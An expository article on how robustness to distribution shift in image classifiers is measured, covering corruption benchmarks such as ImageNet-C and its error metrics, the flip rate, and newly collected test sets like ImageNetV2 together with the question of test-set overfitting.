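# Measuring robustness to distribution shift separately from clean accuracy

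## Why a score on shifted data does not by itself measure robustness

Robustness to distribution shift is a machine-learning model's ability to stay accurate when its inputs differ from the data it learned from. Much of the work on measuring it concerns image classifiers, programs that name the main object in a photograph. A typical classifier is VGG-16, a neural network with 138 million adjustable numbers that its developers tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet's training set, the part a model learns from, has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes (Dodge and Karam, 2016, *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*). The test set contains photographs not used in training, so a model cannot do well on them by memory alone.

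Accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unmodified test set. Many ImageNet papers report "top-5" accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the model's five best guesses, because a photograph may show several objects but has only one label. Differences between scores are given in percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 60% is a fall of 30 points. It is also a loss of one third of the original score, and it matters which of these two descriptions is used.

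A model that scores well on clean data can do much worse when the data changes. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, measured VGG-16's top-5 accuracy at 90.88% on sharp ImageNet photographs. When they blurred the same photographs as a badly focused lens would, accuracy fell to 60.97% at the strongest setting. After brief further training on a mix of sharp and blurred images, the network reached 87.01% on the blurred set and still scored 90.59% on the sharp one. The blurred photographs were therefore still recognizable, and most of the thirty-point drop came from the difference between the test images and the training images. Such a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is tested or used on is called a distribution shift.

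### Kinds of shift

An experimenter creates a synthetic shift by altering existing examples, for instance by blurring the images in a test set. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use "natural" only for shifts between sets of unmodified images, such as photographs that two teams collected in different ways. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from another.

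Synthetic shifts are easy to control. The experimenter knows exactly what changed, can adjust the severity, and has the sharp original of every blurred picture, so any lost accuracy must come from the blur. Blur, noise, fog and compression are called corruptions when they leave the correct label unchanged. A natural shift is closer to what a model meets in use, but lighting, viewpoint, choice of subject and labelling habits may all change together, and one test set may be easier than the other. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to pick out images containing a person and scored it by average precision, which is high when the images with a person rank above those without. Trained on ImageNet, it scored 20.7 on ImageNet's own images and 33.9 on average across five other datasets, a "drop" of minus 63%. The average was higher because two of the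 five sets were easy, with scores of 61.0 and 76.7. On natural shifts, a drop depends on the pair of test sets as well as the model, so it is safest to compare drops only between models tested on the same two sets.

A separate distinction concerns who or what picks the alteration. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average. Draw a corruption c at random, roughly as often as it occurs in the world, apply it to an image x with label y, and record the probability that the classifier f still answers correctly:

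corruption robustness = average over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Adversarial robustness replaces the average by a minimum. The alteration δ is a tiny change to the pixels, smaller than some budget b, and an attacker tailors it to the classifier:

adversarial robustness = minimum over δ smaller than b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Suppose that 99 out of 100 possible noise patterns leave a classifier's answer on a photograph correct and the other one makes it wrong. The average-case score on that photograph is 99%, but the worst-case score is zero, because an attacker would choose the one that works. Which score to measure depends on whether the classifier faces an attacker. Dodge and Karam thought such carefully chosen noise was unlikely to occur in ordinary practice, where bad focus and cheap sensors degrade images. Taori and colleagues also work mainly on non-adversarial shifts, but they call adversarial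 examples a genuine security problem.

### Two models, two rankings

Even with a fixed shift and no attacker, it is not obvious which of two models is more robust. Taori and colleagues give an invented example in which model A scores 80% on the clean test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points from its clean score, while A loses 5. Taori and colleagues would call A more robust, despite its lower accuracy on the shifted data.

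The two rankings answer different questions. A hospital or carmaker that must install one of the models, and expects inputs like those in the shifted set, should choose B because it gets more answers right. B is also the better choice for any mixture of clean and shifted inputs. If half of the images are clean and half shifted, B averages 83% and A 77.5%. The drop is more useful for asking how well a clean score will hold up when conditions change, or whether something in A's design or training protects it and would be worth copying into a stronger model. If a harsher shift doubled each model's drop, A would score 70% and B 62%, and the buyer should choose A instead. The four scores don't guarantee that losses would grow this way, and the drop is informative about robustness only to the extent that it carries over to untested shifts.

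Clean accuracy is a confounder when models are ranked by shifted accuracy, because it also affects the shifted score. B finishes one point ahead of A, but it started ten points ahead. Real networks show the same problem. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, asked three networks and five human observers to sort photographs into 16 categories, with and without added noise. At a fairly low noise level, VGG-16 fell from 89.91% to 44.02%, GoogLeNet from 81.70% to 34.02% and AlexNet from 70.00% to 19.29%. The networks ranked in the same order with noise as without it, so the noisy scores on their own give no reason to think that VGG-16 is especially resistant to noise. The human observers, who saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, scored 80.50% without noise, below two of the three networks, and 75.13% with it. Higher clean accuracy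 can't explain their 31-point lead over VGG-16 on the noisy pictures, because their clean accuracy was lower.

The same confusion affects claims about new training methods. If a method raises a model's accuracy on shifted images from 75% to 76%, the model may have become more robust or just slightly better at classifying images in general. According to Taori and colleagues, papers typically presented such gains as proof of robustness, though in many cases the model's higher accuracy on clean images was enough to explain them.

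### Four ways of reporting the result

Researchers have since reported robustness in four main ways, and models A and B show how they differ.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shifted score | shifted accuracy | 75% | 76% | right answers on shifted data, whatever their cause |
| Drop | clean − shifted accuracy | 5 points | 14 points | losing few points |
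| Ratio | shifted ÷ clean accuracy | 0.94 | 0.84 | keeping a large share of the clean score |
| Distance from a predicted score | shifted accuracy − the shifted accuracy expected at that clean accuracy | depends on other models | depends on other models | beating models of equal clean accuracy |

All four measures are in use. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering* (2024) reports raw accuracy averaged over corruptions, and adds the relative loss because the average alone may not suit robustness evaluation. Hendrycks and Dietterich's mean corruption error (mCE) is also a raw score, calculated by dividing a model's errors by a reference model's errors. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) describes accuracy on corrupted data as a mixture of accuracy and robustness, and subtracts clean accuracy to isolate robustness. *BRUCE*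 (2026), a current benchmark for scientific images, uses one minus the ratio. Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness, the distance from a predicted score, and *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) applies it to pre-trained models. Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. *RobustFormer* (2024) calls a rescaled drop "absolute robustness" and the ratio "relative robustness", whereas Taori and colleagues use "relative robustness" for the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes in a given model.

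The drop and the ratio both make very weak models look robust. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 classes scores about 0.1% on any test set, so its drop is about zero and its ratio is about 1. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a text model can likewise be robust and still perform poorly. The two measures can also disagree about less extreme models. If one model falls from 90% to 80% and another falls from 50% to 42%, the weaker model has the smaller drop (8 points against 10), but the stronger one has the better ratio (0.89 against 0.84). The ratio of error rates favors the weaker model again, because its errors rise by only about a sixth while the stronger model's errors double.

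Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) objected in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* that a percentage loss hides the starting score, because losing 75% of a score of 100 does not mean the same as losing 75% of a score of 25. They instead used an S-shaped curve to map the difference in points onto a scale from 0 to 1, so the loss from 100 to 25 comes out at 0.68 and the loss from 25 to 6.25 at 0.55. But the curve always rises with the difference, so it ranks models in the same order as the plain drop in points and again gives an advantage to models with low clean scores, which have fewer points to lose.

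Some recent work looks outside these four. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) objects to using the same numbers for performance and robustness, and mainly checks whether a model's output stays the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. This avoids the confounder, but a model that repeats the same wrong answer counts as perfectly consistent. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) counts how many places a model gains or loses in a ranking when noise is added to the images. This can be informative with a large pool of models, but with only A and B it shows no change, because B ranks first both times.

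### Practice before 2018

Speech recognition had shared test sets of noisy data long before computer vision had shared sets of distorted images. The best known were the Aurora databases, most of which added noise artificially to clean recordings. *Deep Learning for Environmentally Robust Speech Recognition* (Zhang, Geiger and colleagues, 2017) counts them among the earliest. They made it natural to report clean and noisy results side by side. *Evaluation of the SPLICE Algorithm on the Aurora2 Database* (Droppo, Deng and Acero, 2001), which tested a method for cleaning up noisy speech, gave word accuracy separately for each noise level. With a recogniser trained on clean speech, accuracy was 99.02% without noise, 97.95% with faint noise and 53.44% with noise as loud as the voice. The paper also separated results for noises used in the method's training from results for new noises. In vision,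 each paper chose its own distortions. Dodge and Karam used blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression on 10,000 ImageNet images; Vasiljevic and colleagues used only blur, in several shapes; *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) used motion blur, defocus blur, Gaussian noise and a combination of them; Geirhos and colleagues used grayscale, contrast, a different type of noise and a new distortion meant to imitate peripheral vision. Tests on unmodified photographs from other datasets were rarer still, and Torralba and Efros had found virtually no papers that trained on one dataset and tested on another.

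Results from such papers are hard to compare, even when the distortion has the same name. Vasiljevic and colleagues found that VGG-16 scored 62.38% under one setting of Gaussian blur when they resized the images to 256 pixels on the shorter side, but 19.76% under the same blur at 512 pixels. This gap of more than 42 points does not appear in the results on sharp images, where the two sizes differed by about a tenth of a point. Because researchers chose their own distortions, they could also easily select a flattering result. Dodge and Karam found their networks very sensitive to blur and noise but surprisingly resistant to compression, so the same network could look fragile or robust depending on which tests a paper reported. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that a fixed, public set of corruptions should prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking".

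## 2018 to 2019: fixed sets of image corruptions

The preprint *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) introduced ImageNet-C, a fixed, public set of corrupted photographs. The revised version, published in 2019, has identical main results but a looser rule about training data and a different second dataset.

### How ImageNet-C works

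ImageNet-C starts from the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 labelled photographs that most researchers use as their test set. A program applies 15 types of corruption to each photograph at five severities, which gives 75 altered copies of each one and 3.75 million images in all. The types belong to four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise (typical of poor light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (scattered wrong-colored pixels, as from bit errors)
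- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation (stretching small regions of the image), pixelation and JPEG compression

The mildest settings are sometimes hard to notice, and the harshest nearly destroy the picture. Where possible, the program also varies the corruption randomly, so no two photographs have the same fog.

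A failed experiment in Hendrycks and Dietterich shows why the set needs so many types of corruption. They cleaned the images with a standard noise-removal filter before classifying them, and the overall score got worse. They thought the filter had probably also smoothed away fine detail in images that had no noise. A test with noise alone could have made the filter look like an improvement.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a noisy image also has slight compression damage. Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues pointed out in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) that this compression alters the corruptions, and reported separate scores on 12 of the corruption types without it.

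The corruptions have also been applied to other datasets, including CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Experiments on the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10-C, need much less compute. The 2018 preprint warned that results on images this small do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones, but the 2019 paper still supplied CIFAR-10-C. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) counts 19 corruption types in the CIFAR versions, because these include four extra types that ImageNet-C keeps apart for validation. An average over 19 types is not directly comparable with one over 15. According to *PDE+* (2023), papers typically report average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C along with the two metrics described next.

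### Corruption error and relative corruption error

The top-1 error is the share of images for which a network's first guess is wrong. Let E(f, s, c) be the top-1 error of network f on corruption type c at severity s, and E(f, clean) its error on the unaltered photographs. Corruption error (CE) compares f with AlexNet, a network from 2012 that is much less accurate than its successors:

CE(f, c) = [ sum over s of E(f, s, c) ] / [ sum over s of E(AlexNet, s, c) ]

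Mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, and lower is better. Papers usually report it multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are much harder than others. Fog often hides the object, whereas extra brightness usually leaves it visible. AlexNet's average error over the five severities is 81.9% on fog and 56.5% on brightness. After the division, a score of 80 on either corruption means the model makes four fifths as many errors as AlexNet.

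The division does nothing about clean accuracy. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, call corruption error useful for comparing networks with different clean error rates, but every network's errors are divided by the same AlexNet numbers, so a network that is simply more accurate still gets a better score. Hendrycks and Dietterich were aware of this and added a second metric, which uses the rise in error instead of the error itself:

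relative CE(f, c) = [ sum over s of ( E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean) ) ] / [ sum over s of ( E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean) ) ]

Relative mCE is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruption types. The clean error should be subtracted at every severity, but both versions of the paper print the formula without the inner brackets, so a reader might subtract it only once, from the sum of all five errors. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) prints the brackets. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, defines the numerator as the average, over severities, of the error minus the clean error, which gives the same ratio.

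The published scores of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, can be used to check this. Its corruption error is 80 for Gaussian noise and 57 for brightness. Multiplying these by AlexNet's errors gives ResNet-50's error rates, and subtraction gives the remaining figures.

| | Gaussian noise | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, clean error | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| AlexNet, corrupted error | 88.6% | 56.5% |
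| AlexNet, rise | 45.1 points | 13.0 points |
| ResNet-50, clean error | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| ResNet-50, corrupted error | 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9% | 0.57 × 56.5 = 32.2% |
| ResNet-50, rise | 47.0 points | 8.3 points |
| Corruption error | 80 | 57 |
| Relative corruption error | 47.0 / 45.1 = 104 | 8.3 / 13.0 = 64 |

The paper's relative scores are 104 and 62. The small difference for brightness comes from the rounding of 57. The AlexNet figures agree with those in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), which gives them to six decimals. If the clean error were subtracted only once, the Gaussian score would be (5 × 70.9 − 23.9) / (5 × 88.6 − 43.5), or about 83, well below the published 104.

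ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on images with Gaussian noise, but its relative corruption error is slightly worse because its lead shrinks from 19.6 points on clean photographs to 17.7 on noisy ones. Under the brightness corruption, its lead grows to 24.3 points, so it does better than AlexNet on both metrics. A network's relative corruption error is below 100 only when its lead over AlexNet is larger on corrupted images than on clean ones.

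### What the networks scored

The table gives results for ten networks, all trained only on clean ImageNet images. The last column gives results on ImageNet-P, a companion test explained below. "BN" stands for batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside a network.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
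| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 | 112.6 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| VGG-19 + BN | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, while relative mCE rose slightly to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that higher accuracy explained most of the improvement, and that from AlexNet to ResNet "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". The error rates before division by AlexNet's lead to the same conclusion. Averaged over all 75 corruptions, AlexNet's error is about 79%, roughly 35 points above its clean error, and ResNet-50's is about 61%, roughly 37 points above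 its clean error.

The results are weak evidence for the stronger suggestion, in one of the paper's captions, that robustness declined. ResNet-50 has a better relative score than AlexNet on five corruption types and a worse one on ten. Without its two worst scores, 146 on elastic transformation and 132 on JPEG compression, its average would be 99.8.

The conclusion also doesn't extend to the last three rows. DenseNet and ResNeXt are later designs that combine more of a network's intermediate results. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but scores better on both corruption metrics. This is probably the most useful comparison in the paper, because it shows that a network's design can affect robustness separately from accuracy. Larger versions of DenseNet and ResNeXt did better still. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that corruption robustness might be a better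 guide to future progress than clean error.

They also wrote that "superhuman" classifiers were "decidedly subhuman". The evidence for this comes from earlier comparisons, such as Geirhos and colleagues' study of noisy pictures, not from human scores on ImageNet-C.

### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

Average accuracy does not reveal whether a network's predictions are unstable, which they can be if, for instance, its answer keeps changing while a camera moves slightly. The 2019 paper introduced ImageNet-P to measure this. Each validation photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames, made with one of ten kinds of change: two kinds of noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, shifting, rotation, tilt and scaling. In most sequences each frame slightly alters the one before, so a photograph might slide sideways one pixel at a time. In the noise sequences each frame is the clean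 photograph with a little new noise added.

The flip probability FP(f, p) is the share of frames on which network f gives a different top answer from the frame before. For noise, where the order of the frames means nothing, the comparison is with the clean first frame. The flip rate again divides by AlexNet's result:

flip rate(f, p) = FP(f, p) / FP(AlexNet, p)

A network's flip rate is how often its top answer changes within a sequence, as a percentage of how often AlexNet's does. In the scaling sequences, for example, ResNet-18's top answer changes between neighboring frames 15.6% of the time and AlexNet's 23.5% of the time, so ResNet-18's flip rate is 15.6 / 23.5, or 66%. The mean flip rate (mFR) is the average over the ten kinds of change. The mean top-5 distance measures how much a network's five best guesses change order or drop off the list.

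None of these formulas uses the correct label, so mFR, like other measures of consistency, needs to be read together with accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not define a relative version because they found no natural way to write one.

Stability and corruption robustness are different properties. VGG-19 has a higher mCE than ResNet-18 but a lower flip rate. ResNet-50's flip rate is 42% below AlexNet's, so the finding that little had changed since AlexNet applies only to corruptions. The paper also states that batch normalization made VGG-19 less robust to these small changes. VGG-19's top-5 distance did worsen, from 78.6 to 80.5, but its flip rate improved slightly, from 66.9 to 65.1.

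The 2018 preprint had a different companion dataset, Icons-50, with 10,000 icons in 50 classes, collected from technology companies. Hendrycks and Dietterich trained networks on every company's icons except Microsoft's, then tested them on Microsoft's. The ResNet scored 58.3%, the ResNeXt 51.8% and the DenseNet 48.5%, the reverse of the ranking expected from ImageNet-C. These were small networks trained from scratch on icons, so the comparison is loose, but it is an early sign that a design that performs well on blur and noise does not necessarily perform well on a new drawing style. The preprint also redrew ImageNet photographs in the style of other pictures and scored the result as a sixteenth corruption. ResNet-50's corruption error on it was 92, higher than on any of the 15 standard types.

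### The rule against training on the test corruptions

ImageNet-C is meant to measure how a network handles corruptions it has not seen before. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know whether networks can cope with these as easily as people cope with a new photo filter. Researchers may train on the ImageNet training set and any other data, but in the preprint Hendrycks and Dietterich forbid training on the 75 test corruptions. In the 2019 version, they only discourage this and ask researchers to state clearly whether they did it. They also explicitly permit other distortions, such as uniform noise, and the usual cropping and mirroring of training images. Researchers can use four extra corruption types to choose settings during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (as from rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

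*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) provides the best justification for the rule against training on the test corruptions. Its dataset consists of small images of handwritten digits with 31 types of corruption. A simple network trained on clean digits averaged 90.4% accuracy on the corrupted ones. Mu and Gilmer then trained it further on 30 of the types, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each type. The average rose only to 91.7%. When they trained on all 31 types, it reached 98.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from having seen the test corruption in training, so the 98.0% does not measure robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

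The averages combine very different results for different types. Accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56.3% to 87.4% even when shifting was the type left out, perhaps because the other 30 included rotation, scaling and shearing. Accuracy on digits with an inverted stripe through the middle fell from 91.5% to 75.4%. Training on a corruption close to a test corruption can therefore help a great deal, and the rule does not define "close". Uniform noise is allowed although it looks much like Gaussian noise, and from 2019 onward several training methods used alterations that resemble the test corruptions. It is also hard to check whether networks trained on huge collections of web images follow the rule, since some of those images are bound to be blurred or compressed.

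### Weaknesses of the metrics

Any baseline gives a usable mCE, but the choice can change how networks rank, because it determines how much each corruption counts. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that for the division "any baseline will do", even an imaginary network that is always wrong, in which case mCE is just the average error. With AlexNet as the baseline, one point of error on brightness moves the score about 1.6 times as much as one point on Gaussian noise. Suppose network P has errors of 70% on Gaussian noise and 32% on brightness, and network Q has 74% and 29%. P has the lower average error, 51.0% against 51.5%. After division by AlexNet's errors, Q has the lower score, 67.4 against 67.8. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average next to mCE, so readers can see whether they rank networks differently.

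Scores with different references are not comparable. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.753 against AlexNet and 1.00 against itself. Their training method, which adds noise to random patches of the training images, lowers the score against AlexNet by 5% and the score against the ordinary ResNet-50 by 13%. Part of this difference may come from the images, since the ResNet-50 comparison also leaves out three corruption types and the extra JPEG compression. On CIFAR they used a separate reference for each network design, so those scores measure how much a method helps a given design but can't be used to tell which design is more robust.

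Papers also use the same metric names for different formulas. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) uses "mCE" for an average error without any division. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), which is about microscope images of tissue, defines relative corruption error as corrupted error divided by clean error. ResNet-50 would score about 2.6 on ImageNet-C by that definition and AlexNet about 1.8, a far bigger advantage for AlexNet than the original formula gives it. Wang and colleagues complain that many papers on corruption robustness do not report mCE.

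Relative mCE has a further problem when a corruption barely affects the reference network, because the score then divides by a very small number. In an extreme case from Mu and Gilmer's results, the reference network lost 8.5 points on average across the 15 corruption types in their final benchmark, while a network trained to resist adversarial attacks lost 19.6, or 2.3 times as much. The ratio of these averages would give a score of about 230, but the second network's relative mCE was 449. On brightened digits the reference lost only 1.9 points and the other network 53.8, a ratio of 28, and this corruption alone contributed 42% of the final score. The effect is milder on ImageNet-C, where SqueezeNet's relative score of 229 on JPEG compression raises its average from 110 to 118.

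Weighting the 15 types equally is also a choice, and Laugros and colleagues tested its effect. They trained networks on one corruption at a time and measured how much this helped with each of the others. The three noises, the four blurs and pixelation overlapped the most, so more than half of the benchmark measures closely related abilities. Four training methods known to do well on ImageNet-C all helped more with these eight types than with the other seven. Of these methods, ANT lowered the average corruption error by 21 on the eight types and by 5 on the seven, while AugMix lowered it by 15 and 8. ANT has the better overall score, but AugMix would overtake it if the eight overlapping types had less than a third of the total weight. The definition of corruption robustness that Hendrycks and Dietterich started from requires weights that match how often corruptions occur in practice, but nobody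 has shown that equal weights do.

Averaging over severities can also hide changes in how networks rank. *Noisy Learning for Neural ODEs Acts as a Robustness Locus Widening* (2022) reports each severity separately. In its tests on photographs of house numbers, the network ODENet kept more of its accuracy than a ResNet when one type of blur was mild (95.3% against 93.7%) but less when it was strongest (13.6% against 21.3%). The ResNet ranks higher on the average over the five severities, which is the wrong ranking for someone who expects only mild blur.

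The most serious objection to relative mCE is that, like the plain drop in accuracy, it can make an inaccurate network look robust. Random guessing gets a perfect relative mCE of zero, but an mCE of about 129. Real networks show a weaker form of this effect. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with 80.1% clean accuracy, about four points more than the one in the 2019 paper, and a DenseNet-121 with 75.6%. The ResNet-50 had a better mCE (68.0 against 72.1) but a worse relative mCE (98.3 against 93.2).

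AlexNet benefits from its high clean error. It is already wrong on 43.5% of clean photographs, so it can lose at most 56.5 points, whereas ResNet-50 can lose 76.1. If a corruption made every picture unrecognizable, both networks would be wrong almost every time, but ResNet-50 would get a relative corruption error of about 135. AlexNet's error under impulse noise is 92.3%, which is close to that limit. The limit can't explain all of ResNet-50's high relative scores, though, because the worst are on elastic transformation and JPEG compression, where AlexNet is wrong only 60 to 65% of the time. To decide whether ResNet-50 is fragile on those corruptions, one would need to know how many points a network with its clean accuracy normally loses, which can't be learned from a comparison with AlexNet alone.

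## 2018 to 2020: newly collected test sets

ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of old photographs, so it doesn't measure how models handle new ones. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups collected new photographs and tested existing models on them. They also wanted to know whether clean accuracy was still trustworthy after researchers had used the same test images for years.

A test score is a fair estimate of future accuracy only if the test images had no influence on the model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) therefore recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end. But researchers tried each new idea on the same CIFAR-10 or ImageNet test images, kept what scored well and built on each other's results. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), if nobody consults the test set while designing a model, the chance error in its score is roughly 1/√N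 for N test images, or about one percentage point for 10,000. That guarantee no longer holds once researchers design models after seeing how earlier ones scored. Scores can then rise because the models suit those particular images, which is called adaptive overfitting.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

To test for this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, repeated CIFAR-10's original collection procedure as closely as they could. CIFAR-10 comes from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures sorted under about 75,000 search keywords. They looked up the keyword of every CIFAR-10 image and drew new images from the same keywords in the same proportions. Matching the keywords mattered because the most common one in the airplane class is "stealth_bomber", and a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. One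 researcher picked about 9,000 candidates using the original labelling instructions, and another removed unclear ones. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was finished. The result, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images.

A year later the same group did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). They took candidate pictures from the photo site Flickr, uploaded in a similar period to the originals. As in the original project, paid online workers saw grids of 48 pictures and ticked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who tick a picture is its selection frequency. The researchers mixed original ImageNet pictures into the grids, estimated the distribution of their selection frequencies in each class, and chose ten new pictures per class to match it. The resulting 10,000 pictures are the main version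 of ImageNetV2.

Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table shows some of the models, including two older methods that do not use deep networks (random features and Fisher vectors).

| Test | Model | Old test set | New test set | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
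| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

In top-5 accuracy, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress.

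### Overfitting or harder images

Let A(S) be a model's accuracy on the old test set and A(S′) its accuracy on the new one. A(D) and A(D′) are the accuracies it would have on unlimited images from the old and the new source. The loss then has three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is overfitting to the old test images, the second is a difference between the two sources, and the third is chance in drawing the new sample. The effect of chance is too small to explain the results, since with 10,000 images it moves a score by at most about one point in 95% of cases. The other two cannot be separated for a single model, because nobody can measure A(D).

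Comparing many models helps test whether overfitting was the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so if it were, they should have improved on the old images but little or not at all on the new ones. Instead, the rankings barely changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

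Better models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy on the new test sets, but this pattern is clear only on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the Fisher vectors were by far the weakest entry and lost about as much as PNASNet. The CIFAR-10 pattern reverses when losses are measured by the ratio of error rates. The PyramidNet's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while cuda-convnet's roughly doubled. This is a reason not to treat the smaller losses as proof that the better models were more robust, but it doesn't support the overfitting explanation, which predicts that progress would stall on new images.

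A milder form of overfitting could also have escaped notice, because if reuse had inflated every model's score by the same few points, the rankings and gains would look the same. Ruling this out requires old and new test data from exactly the same source. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found such data at Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public score throughout the competition and their private score only at the end. Overfitting to the public part would show up as a gap between the two scores.

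Across 120 competitions, Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of overfitting from test set reuse. Even among the top submissions, any such effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had a test set of only a few hundred examples or a split that wasn't random. In one competition on brain recordings, the organizers divided the test data by person, so the public and private parts came from different people.

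It is less clear why reuse did so little harm. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may extract only limited information from the test set, or that the networks people train are too similar to overfit in very different ways. Neither explanation guarantees that reuse is safe elsewhere. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at automated searches for training settings and found some overfitting to the validation data in about 40% of runs. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison on the test set, though this is common practice.

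### How the choice of images produced the drop

The best evidence that the images mattered comes from two further versions of ImageNetV2. All three versions draw on the same pool of Flickr candidates, and the researchers checked each by hand for wrong labels. The versions differ only in selection frequency, or how often workers had ticked the pictures. The original ImageNet pictures averaged a selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment.

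| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of selection rule changes the average score by about 14 points. That is as large as the range of accuracy among the tested networks that came after AlexNet, excluding the SqueezeNets, which were designed to match it. The claim that "ImageNet models lose 12 points on new photographs" is therefore true for only one selection rule.

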